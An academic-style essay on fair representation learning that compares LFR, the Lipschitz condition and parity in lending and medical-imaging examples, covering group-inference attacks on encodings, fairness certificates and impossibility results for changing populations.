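Group-aware encodings are an exception to one step in Jones and colleagues' argument, the claim that an encoding independent of the group can use only the features that the outcome produces. In the recruitment example, separate weights for S and T gave an encoding that hides the group and still separates talented candidates from the rest.

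Whenever base rates differ between the groups, no encoding can both keep everything useful for predicting repayment and hide the group. If an encoding keeps everything useful, we can calculate each person's best estimated chance of repaying from it. If it also hides the group, these estimates have the same distribution in S and in T, and so the same average. But the average of the best estimates in a group is the group's base rate, so the base rates must be equal.

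Jones and colleagues compared a standard adversarial fairness method with ordinary training on two sets of chest X-rays, two of skin images and one of retinal images. They ran eleven tests, each pairing a dataset with age, sex, race or skin type. When the training and test images came from the same distribution, the fairness method was never clearly more accurate for either group, and it was sometimes clearly less accurate.

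The method did the most damage where the images revealed the least about the group. Jones and colleagues suggest that faint group information may be entangled with signs of disease, so that the method removes both. This is an objection to LFR and its successors only if the aim is accurate prediction. Someone who values parity for its own sake may accept the loss, and Jones and colleagues don't argue that this is a mistake.

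### When the data change

Hiding the group can improve predictions if the training data contain a pattern that will be absent when the system is used. Jones and colleagues tested this by damaging one group's records in the training data but not in the test data. They corrupted the group's images, dropped some of its cases to change the disease rate, or mislabeled some of its patients.

The fair method improved accuracy for the group with corrupted images, but only when the images made it easy to tell which group a patient belonged to. It brought little benefit when disease rates were altered or labels were wrong, and it often reduced accuracy for both groups when they were hard to tell apart.

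How well a classifier can predict sex from a medical image varies widely. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025), a classifier given images from a random man and a random woman could tell which was which about 98% of the time with chest X-rays, but only 64% of the time with one set of retinal photographs. Other software has predicted sex from retinal images very accurately, so the figure depends on the data and the model as well as the body part.

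Jones and Glocker also relabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. Where the group was hard to identify, accuracy didn't fall significantly, because the model learned one rule for everybody and the correct labels outweighed the false ones. Where the group was easy to identify, the model could learn a separate rule for it and keep underdiagnosing it. The fair method's failure on wrong labels is therefore rather disappointing, since preventing separate rules should help. Nobody tested LFR in these experiments, but the results suggest that bias in a data set is not enough to justify a fair encoding, because the type of bias also matters.

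Such tests are hard to run on real data. They require biased data for training and unbiased data for testing, but an owner with unbiased data could train on it and wouldn't need a fair encoding. This is why Jones and colleagues had to introduce the bias themselves.

### What would settle the dispute for a given task

Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on parity. If the rates are about equal, Zhao and Gordon's bound is close to zero, and a large parity gap probably comes from the features or the classifier. If they differ, the owner needs to find out whether the recorded difference is real.

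A lender could investigate this by making small loans to randomly chosen low scorers from both groups, with the same terms and the same leniency on late payments. If low scorers in S repay more often than those in T, the score understates how likely people in S are to repay, and the metric should change. About 200 low scorers from each group would be enough to give the lender an 80% chance of detecting a difference between repayment rates of 10% and 20%.

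Finding the causes of a real difference requires other evidence. Jones and Glocker want an expert in the field to examine each causal path from group membership to the data and decide which ones are fair. They argue that no method can avoid this step, because opposing causal explanations can fit the same data equally well. In their medical examples, one group of patients gets scans at a later stage of disease, another is sicker because of poor access to care, and a third has worse labels because software reads medical reports less accurately in some languages. Better labels would solve the third problem but not the second, where the patients really are sicker and a classifier that hid this might leave them untreated.

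The owner can then measure how parity affects errors by training classifiers at several parity levels and counting each type of error in each group. The lender should also follow borrowers after they default, because the case for parity is much weaker if most of them end up worse off than they would have been without the loan.

If the trial loans show that low scorers in S repay as rarely as those in T, and that default does lasting damage, parity in lending would harm many of the people it is supposed to help. The Lipschitz condition with the score as its metric would then be the better choice, even if the low scores result from injustice. If low scorers in S instead repay nearly as often as high scorers in T, the large difference in scores is mostly measurement error. LFR's pressure towards parity would then correct it without anyone specifying a new metric, provided the owner trains it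 on the repayments from the trial and not on the old records.

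## Whether the guarantee holds for new people and hostile users

After a data owner chooses a metric or a level of parity, vendors use the result on applicants the owner may never have seen and for purposes the owner may dislike. Zemel and colleagues expect their encoding to cope with this, and write that a vendor can use it "in a black-box fashion to turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". Their proof is narrower than that claim because it covers the groups' average scores but not the decisions a lender makes by applying a cutoff to them.

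### What a cutoff does to parity

In the lending example, the encoding with prototypes at −1.5 and 0.5 gives both groups an average chance of about 0.80 of being assigned to the upper prototype. In S, the chance is 0.78 for low scorers and 0.98 for high scorers. In T, it is 0.62 for low scorers and 0.82 for high scorers. A lender who receives these numbers and accepts everyone above 0.80 therefore accepts only the high scorers, who make up 10% of S and 90% of T. This is the same 80-point gap as before the encoding.

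This lender may mean no harm. Any lender who minimises errors on past data will find the cutoff at 0.80, because it accepts everyone who would repay and refuses everyone who would default. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) calls such a lender an accuracy-driven user, as opposed to a malicious user, who wants to harm a group.

A malicious lender can do even more damage with this encoding. The four numbers are all different, so each one identifies a person's group as well as their score. A lender who knows the group of a few past customers can work out that 0.78 and 0.98 mean S, then refuse everyone with those numbers, which brings the gap to 100 points. The lender couldn't have done this with the raw scores, because members of S and T with the same score would have looked identical. The separate feature weights let LFR reach parity without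 treating everyone alike, but they also mean that the full probabilities can be used to infer a person's group.

The owner can block both lenders by drawing one prototype for each person and telling the vendor only which one was drawn. About 80% of each group draws the upper prototype, so no rule based on the draw can favour either group noticeably. But the draw destroys information. Of the 1,000 applicants, about 202 draw the lower prototype, and about 148 of those would repay. If both kinds of mistake cost a lender the same, it would therefore lend to this group as well, and so to everybody. The draws are more useful to the lender when the encoding has the very steep weight for S.

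### From guessing the group to favouring it

The malicious lender's trick works whenever people's groups can be guessed from an encoding better than by chance. Suppose someone guesses correctly for 70% of S and 80% of T. The average, 75%, is the balanced accuracy, and blind guessing achieves 50%. A lender who accepts everyone guessed to be in T then accepts 80% of T and the 30% of S mistaken for T, a gap of 50 points. Conversely, the decisions of any rule with a 50-point gap can be used to guess groups with a balanced accuracy of 75%.

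Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) state in *Fair Representation* that if the total variation distance between the two groups' encodings is α, the best possible balanced accuracy in predicting the group from an encoding is (1 + α)/2, and no later classifier can have a parity gap above α. Trying to recover the group therefore also tests the largest parity gap a hostile lender could produce.

Zemel and colleagues ran such a test in 2013, and their accuracy at predicting the group fell significantly towards 50% on all three data sets. But they used a linear predictor, which the parity proof already covers. If parity is exact, the predictor's average guess must be the same in both groups, so it can't do better than naming the larger group every time. In the lending example, a linear predictor could get no information about the group from the encoding, while someone with a list of the four numbers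 could identify everyone's group correctly. The tiny differences they found between women's and men's average assignments concern which prototype a person draws, and don't limit how much someone can infer from the full list of probabilities.

### 110,000 attempts to recover the group

Cerrato and colleagues ran a much harder test on eight methods, including LFR and the variational fair autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues. They used six data sets: Adult, German credit, the COMPAS records, a bank marketing campaign, and census data from Alaska and from Hawaii. They chose those two states because complex models predicted race there much better than linear ones did, which should make race hard to hide.

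For each method and data set, they split the data at random 15 times, tuned the method, and trained it at settings ranging from no weight on fairness to full weight. They then gave the encodings to an automated machine-learning tool, which searched many kinds of model for the one that best predicted the protected attribute. Altogether they trained about 225,000 models, and the tool trained another 110,000.

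Most of the methods did about equally well when judged by their decisions, and putting more weight on fairness made those decisions fairer. The encodings differed far more. For methods that add randomness or use coarse encodings, the tool did little better than guessing once the weight on fairness was high. For the other methods, including LFR, it did much better than guessing at many or all settings. On COMPAS, one adversarially trained method made fair decisions, but people's ethnicity could still be recovered from its encoding.

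Cerrato and colleagues suggest a reason for that mismatch. When the outcome correlates with the group, a weak classifier tends to have a small gap between groups because it makes few distinctions at all. In that case, fair decisions on one task are poor evidence that the encoding is safe to give to other vendors.

The 2013 LFR paper describes a random assignment to one of K prototypes, but Cerrato and colleagues attacked the version in AIF360, a software library, which they found returns the same continuous encoding every time. That encoding is closer to the list of probabilities than to a drawn prototype. The attack is a reasonable test of LFR as Zemel and colleagues used it in their own experiments, but it does not test the safer random version.

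### Why the information survives

Cerrato and colleagues also give a theorem that explains the pattern. Many neural networks use no randomness and apply functions, such as the S-shaped logistic function, that never give two different inputs the same output. If every person's encoding is unique, someone can in principle recover the original data from it. The encoding then contains exactly as much information about the group as the data did, however long the owner trains the network to hide the group.

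The theorem as stated is slightly too strong, because the network's weights can also give different people the same result. For example, a layer that adds two features gives the same result for someone with values 1 and 0 as for someone with 0 and 1. If the weights are 1 and 1.01 instead, the results differ, and training will rarely produce the exact weights that make them equal.

LFR with two prototypes and shared weights is a network of this kind. With the prototypes at 0 and 1 and the weight on the credit score reduced to 0.04, low scorers get 0.49 and high scorers get 0.51. The groups' average scores are then only 1.6 points apart, which nearly satisfies the parity term. But a cutoff at 0.50 restores the whole 80-point gap, because the outputs are closer together but still separate low scorers from high scorers.

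A vendor might accidentally undo the squeezing by rescaling the data before training a classifier, which would turn values of 0.49 and 0.51 into 0 and 1. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* points out that analysts routinely rescale their data, and its tests allow for this. The paper also criticises training an encoder against an adversary and then reporting that the adversary failed, because a stronger adversary may succeed. In its experiments, such checks sometimes passed unfair encodings as fair.

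An encoding can escape the theorem's conclusion by being random or coarse. If it is random, a person who draws the upper prototype could be almost anyone. If it is coarse, different inputs can become identical, as when the owner rounds 0.49 and 0.51 to one decimal place and both become 0.5. Cerrato and colleagues separated the two effects by removing the randomness from a method with random, on-or-off units, and the coarse version still hid the group. But merging some inputs isn't always enough. They also tried a network whose units output zero for every negative input, which the theorem doesn't cover, and it didn't consistently remove group information.

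### Certificates and bounded leakage

A failed attack proves little, since somebody may try a better one. Some newer methods instead calculate a limit that holds for every attacker.

*FARE* (2022) does this by restricting the encoder. Cerrato and colleagues class it with the "hard" clusterings, which put people into a limited number of cells and are coarse enough that their theorem does not apply. With few cells, the owner can compare how many members of each group fall into each one. Suppose there are two cells and about 80% of each group falls into the first. With 1,000 people from each group, the owner can estimate the difference between the groups to within about 3.5 percentage points, and with 100,000, to within about 0.35. This is why *FARE*'s certificates were tighter for income data from the whole United States than for California alone. Every classifier trained on its encodings stayed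 below the certified limit, and *FARE*'s best accuracy was within 1.5% of an ordinary classifier's.

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) uses normalizing flows, which are neural networks that can run backwards, to calculate exactly how likely each encoding is in each group. The owner can then calculate an upper limit on any attacker's accuracy. Despite the theorem, a reversible network can hide a person's group because the method requires knowing each person's group and encodes the groups differently. A member of S and a member of T can therefore have the same encoding, even though no two members of S do.

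In the lending example, an encoding without randomness can hide the group completely only by giving everybody the same value or by pairing S's low scorers with T's high scorers, as the absurd adjustment of the metric did. To avoid both, the owner has to use randomness or accept that the encoding will leak some information about the group.

The certificate in *Fair Normalizing Flows* also depends on knowing each group's data distribution. If the owner must estimate these distributions, the limit holds for the estimates, which may differ from the real distributions.

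Other work limits the mutual information between the encoding and the group, which measures how much one reveals about the other and is zero only if they are independent. *Controllable Guarantees* proves that a limit on mutual information also limits the parity gap of any later classifier. A standard inequality gives a simple version. If I is the mutual information, in natural-logarithm units, and S makes up a share π of the population, then

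$$\text{parity gap}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{I}{2\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

Even a small leak can allow a large gap. If S is 10% of the population and I is 0.01, the gap can be as large as 24 points, and a lender who accepts about half of all applicants can get close to that.

Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, look for the random encoding that keeps the most information about a task while its mutual information with the group stays below a chosen limit. They explain that an owner might not want a limit of zero because, if the encoder doesn't have access to the group and the data are related to the group in a certain way, an encoding that reveals nothing about the group can't reveal anything else either. This happens in the lending example, where anything a group-blind encoding reveals about the score also reveals something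 about the group.

Mutual information is an average, so even when it is low, a rare encoding can reveal someone's group, such as an LFR prototype assigned only to a few women. Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint*, prevent this by limiting how much each value of the encoding can reveal. With their tolerance at 0.1 and S at 10% of the population, the usual chi-squared formula requires S to make up between 7% and 13% of the people with any given encoding. The groups' loan rates could still differ by up to 17 percentage points. Their method also doesn't need direct access to the protected attribute when it encodes someone.

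So far this work is theoretical, with small numerical examples. The owner must know the relevant probabilities, and the simple solution in the second paper assumes there are only as many possible records as groups. That assumption fits a lender with two score levels and two groups, but not one with a full credit file for each applicant.

### When different people apply

All of these limits hold for the population from which the owner's data came. Lechner and colleagues prove that no encoding can guarantee parity for other populations unless the encoding is useless. Any rule that accepts some people and refuses others must accept somebody in one group and refuse somebody in the other. If the rule treats everyone in S the same, some member of T must get the opposite treatment, and if it accepts some members of S and refuses others, any member of T will complete such a pair. In a population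 where half the people are just like the first person and half are just like the second, the rule would accept all of one group and none of the other.

Any encoding that distinguishes between people allows a rule of this kind, so only an encoding that gives everybody the same value is safe for every population. Lechner and colleagues conclude that no encoding built in advance can meet Zemel and colleagues' black-box claim.

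They illustrate the problem with a bank. The encoding's designer has data on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, but a local branch receives 80 applications from the first group and 37 from the second. The danger is that the branch's applicants differ from the members of their groups in the training data. The change in the ratio between the groups isn't a failure by itself, because parity compares the acceptance rates within each group. If the applicants were random members of their groups, the expected rates would still be equal, although with so few people and an acceptance rate of 80%, the actual rates would typically differ by about six points by chance.

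The proof covers deterministic rules. Randomness limits the damage, because people's chances of acceptance can be closer together than 0 and 1. The next table applies three rules from the lending example to branches with different applicants. Under the LFR rule, the lender accepts everyone who draws the upper prototype of the encoding with prototypes at −1.5 and 0.5. The Lipschitz rule is the lender's best choice under the Lipschitz condition when low and high scorers are 0.1 apart.

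| Applicants at the branch | LFR: loan rate, S / T | Fair affirmative action: S / T | Lipschitz rule: S / T |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 80% / 80% | 90% / 90% | 91% / 99% |
| Half of each group has high scores | 88% / 72% | 94% / 50% | 95% / 95% |
| S all high, T all low | 98% / 62% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 90% |
| S all low, T all high | 78% / 82% | 89% / 100% | 90% / 100% |

In the second row the groups are identical, yet LFR produces a gap of 16 points against T because it still corrects for a difference that has disappeared. Fair affirmative action, the procedure that Dwork and colleagues use to force parity, makes the same error and produces a larger gap. The Lipschitz rule never has a gap above 10 points, whoever applies, because its limit comes from comparing pairs of people, and the comparison between two people doesn't change when other applicants join or leave.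 The drawback is that the owner lends to nearly everyone. If the two score levels were at distance 1, the condition would permit a gap of 100 points in either of the last two rows.

Lechner and colleagues also consider the standard that compares error rates, where the problem arises even if the population stays the same. Suppose vendors use one encoding for two different tasks, and it allows perfect predictions for both. A vendor can then apply the perfect rule for the first task to the second, where it makes mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that, unless the groups have equal base rates in both tasks, at least one such misuse produces different error rates in the two groups.

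They accept that parity is achievable when the owner knows the population and it doesn't change. Shen and colleagues, who present their work as a complement to this result, study that case using seven group standards, including parity and several that compare error rates. They show that if an encoding hides the group well and also predicts the outcome well, an accurate vendor will come close to meeting all seven. Doing both is harder when base rates differ.

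### Extending a Lipschitz classifier to new people

The Lipschitz condition copes well with changing populations, but the linear program of Dwork and colleagues still needs a rule for people who weren't on its list. In a remark on a related problem, they mention treating each new person like the nearest person on the list. If everybody has a listed neighbour within distance ε, two people's chances can then differ by at most d(x, y) + 2ε. For example, if each point of difference in credit score adds 0.02 to the distance, and every applicant is within one point of someone on the list, the extra difference is at most four percentage points.

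When there are only two outcomes, a standard construction in mathematics avoids even that. Let p(y) be the chance of a loan for each listed person y. The owner can give a new applicant x the chance

$$p(x)=\min\Bigl(1,\ \min_{y}\,\bigl[p(y)+d(x,y)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

If d obeys the triangle inequality, this extension satisfies the Lipschitz condition exactly, for new people as well as those on the list. Suppose the list contains a person with a score of 50 and a 20% chance of getting a loan, and another with a score of 60 and a 40% chance. A new applicant with a score of 55 gets a sensible 30%, but one with a score of 30 gets 60%, a better chance than either person on the list. The condition allows this because it only limits differences between people's chances, but no lender would want it. Extending fairness to new people is therefore easy for an owner who has the metric, but making the extended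 decisions accurate is harder.

Owners usually prefer to fit a simple formula to past data anyway. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, study what happens then. A formula can satisfy the condition for every pair in the training data and still mistreat some small set of people whom the data happen to leave out. They therefore relax the condition. A classifier h, which gives each person a chance h(x) of the favourable outcome, is approximately fair if

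$$\Pr_{x,x'}\bigl[\,|h(x)-h(x')|>d(x,x')+\gamma\,\bigr]\le\alpha$$

where x and x′ are two random people from the population. At most a share α of all pairs may break the Lipschitz limit by more than γ.

This weaker property carries over from a large enough sample to the population. The proof divides the sample into pairs with no person in common, so the pairs are independent. A thousand applicants give 500 such pairs. An auditor who checks a classifier on 500 fresh pairs and finds no violation can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of all pairs violate the limit. An owner who searches many formulas for one that looks fair on the sample needs more data, because some will look fair by luck. In Rothblum and Yona's bound, halving the margin of error for both α and γ takes 16 times as many people.

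The relaxation also makes fair formulas practical to compute. Rothblum and Yona give efficient algorithms for linear and logistic formulas, but the running time for logistic ones grows exponentially with the steepness of the curve. The algorithms limit the average size of violations rather than their number. If pairs exceed their limits by no more than αγ on average, at most a share α of pairs can exceed them by more than γ.

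Rothblum and Yona prove that learning efficiently under the exact condition is sometimes impossible. They construct two metrics that no fast algorithm can tell apart, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. The first puts any two people at distance 1, so a fair classifier can predict perfectly. The second puts each good applicant at distance 0 from a bad one, in hidden pairs, so any fair classifier is wrong half the time. A fast algorithm that never risks unfairness must behave the same way under both, so it does hardly better than guessing even when perfect prediction would be fair. Rothblum and Yona admit that these metrics are contrived. A metric based on credit scores, for example, would have no such hidden pairs.

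Approximate fairness protects small groups poorly. In the lending example, S has 10 high scorers among the 1,000 applicants. Suppose a lender accepts the 810 high scorers in T and refuses everyone else. If people with the same score are at distance 0 and the two score levels are at distance 1, the only violations are between high scorers in S and high scorers in T, about 1.6% of random pairs. A regulator who set α at 2% would have to call this lender fair, even though it refuses every member of S who would have repaid.

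This guarantee also depends on the population. At a branch where half the applicants are high scorers from S and half are high scorers from T, the same rule would mistreat half of all pairs. Approximate fairness therefore lacks the advantage that the exact Lipschitz condition had in the table.

### Several decisions about one person

Dwork and Ilvento, who used competing advertisers and ten colleges to show that the Lipschitz guarantee can fail when classifiers are combined, found that parity can fail in the same way. Suppose every member of S has a 75% chance of a loan from any one lender, while half of T has a 50% chance and the other half is certain to get one. Each lender then approves 75% of both groups. If everyone applies to two such lenders, who decide independently, 93.75% of S gets at least one loan but only 87.5% of T does. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the gap between any two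 people's chances hasn't grown, so an auditor who checked only parity would see a problem that a comparison of individuals wouldn't show.

Repeated draws also weaken the protection that randomness gives. A website that draws a new prototype whenever someone loads a page will gradually reveal that person's probabilities. In the encoding with prototypes at −1.5 and 0.5, low scorers in S draw the upper prototype 78% of the time and high scorers in T draw it 82% of the time. One draw reveals almost nothing about the group, but after 1,000 draws a vendor who keeps count could guess it correctly about 94% of the time. The Lipschitz limit also loosens, because after k independent draws the treatment of two people can differ by up to k times their distance.

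The owner can solve this by drawing once and giving every vendor the stored result. But then an applicant with an unlucky draw has the same result at every lender, whereas separate draws would have given them several chances.

A lender with a fixed number of loans can't make each decision independently. If it knows all the applicants, it can use Dwork and Ilvento's method, which shuffles them at random and applies a fair classifier to each in turn until the loans run out. If too few succeed, the lender takes people from the end of the list. Dwork and Ilvento also prove that no method can guarantee fairness when applicants arrive over time, in an order that someone hostile might arrange, and the lender doesn't know how many will come.

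### Targets within a protected group

A vendor can also obey parity for a protected group while singling out some of its members. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, the law or the owner protects HIV-positive people, and an advertiser wants to reach them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people are HIV-positive and 20 of those have AIDS. If the advertiser values people with AIDS most, it can show its ad to all 20 of them, none of the other 80, and 20% of the HIV-negative people. Exposure is then 20% in both groups, which satisfies parity exactly.

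The same method can exclude people. The advertiser puts the 20 people with AIDS in one category with 20% of the HIV-negative population, then refuses to deal with anyone in it. Dwork and colleagues describe the lost business as small, but here the advertiser loses 1,980 HIV-negative customers. The loss is small only when few HIV-positive people have AIDS.

LFR does not prevent this if the owner names only HIV status as the protected attribute, because its parity term compares HIV-positive people as a whole with everybody else. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether the Lipschitz condition does better. Their theorem on the Earthmover distance suggests that it can, because the theorem applies to any two groups, including people with AIDS and everyone else. If the metric for an advertisement ignores health and the distance between those groups is 0.05, the shares of the two groups shown the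 advertisement can differ by at most five percentage points. The condition would protect people with AIDS much less in life insurance, where the metric might well include health.

Sometimes nobody intends the exclusion. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a seller of household goods that outbids other advertisers for new mothers' attention. An employer notices that its job ads reach too few women and raises its bids for women in general. This restores parity by reaching more women without young children, but new mothers still don't see the ads. The employer might never discover this, since the law may not allow it to collect data on who is a parent.

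### Paying people to break the guarantee

An owner could settle much of this by paying independent teams to attack the system before any vendor uses it. Each team would get the encodings as vendors would see them, along with some people's group labels, and would try to build the lending rule with the largest parity gap. For LFR, the most useful experiment would repeat Cerrato and colleagues' attacks on drawn prototypes, with one stored draw per person. An ordinary lender should also use the same draws to predict repayment, because an encoding that resists the attacks is still worthless if the lender does no better with it than by lending to everyone.

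The teams should then attack the same encoding on people from elsewhere. The census data that Cerrato and colleagues used cover every American state and several years, so an owner could train on one state and test on another. If the gap stayed small across most states, Lechner and colleagues' worst case would matter little in practice. If it often grew to 16 points, as it did at the branch where both groups had the same scores, the owner would have to retrain the encoding for each place and recheck it every year.

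For a Lipschitz classifier, the teams would need the public metric and the probabilities the classifier assigns to new applicants. They should search for pairs of applicants whose probabilities differ by more than the distance between them, especially in small groups, which random checks mostly miss. An exact extension of the linear program would pass this test by construction, so the owner would learn more by measuring how many good borrowers it refuses among the kinds of applicants the original list didn't cover.
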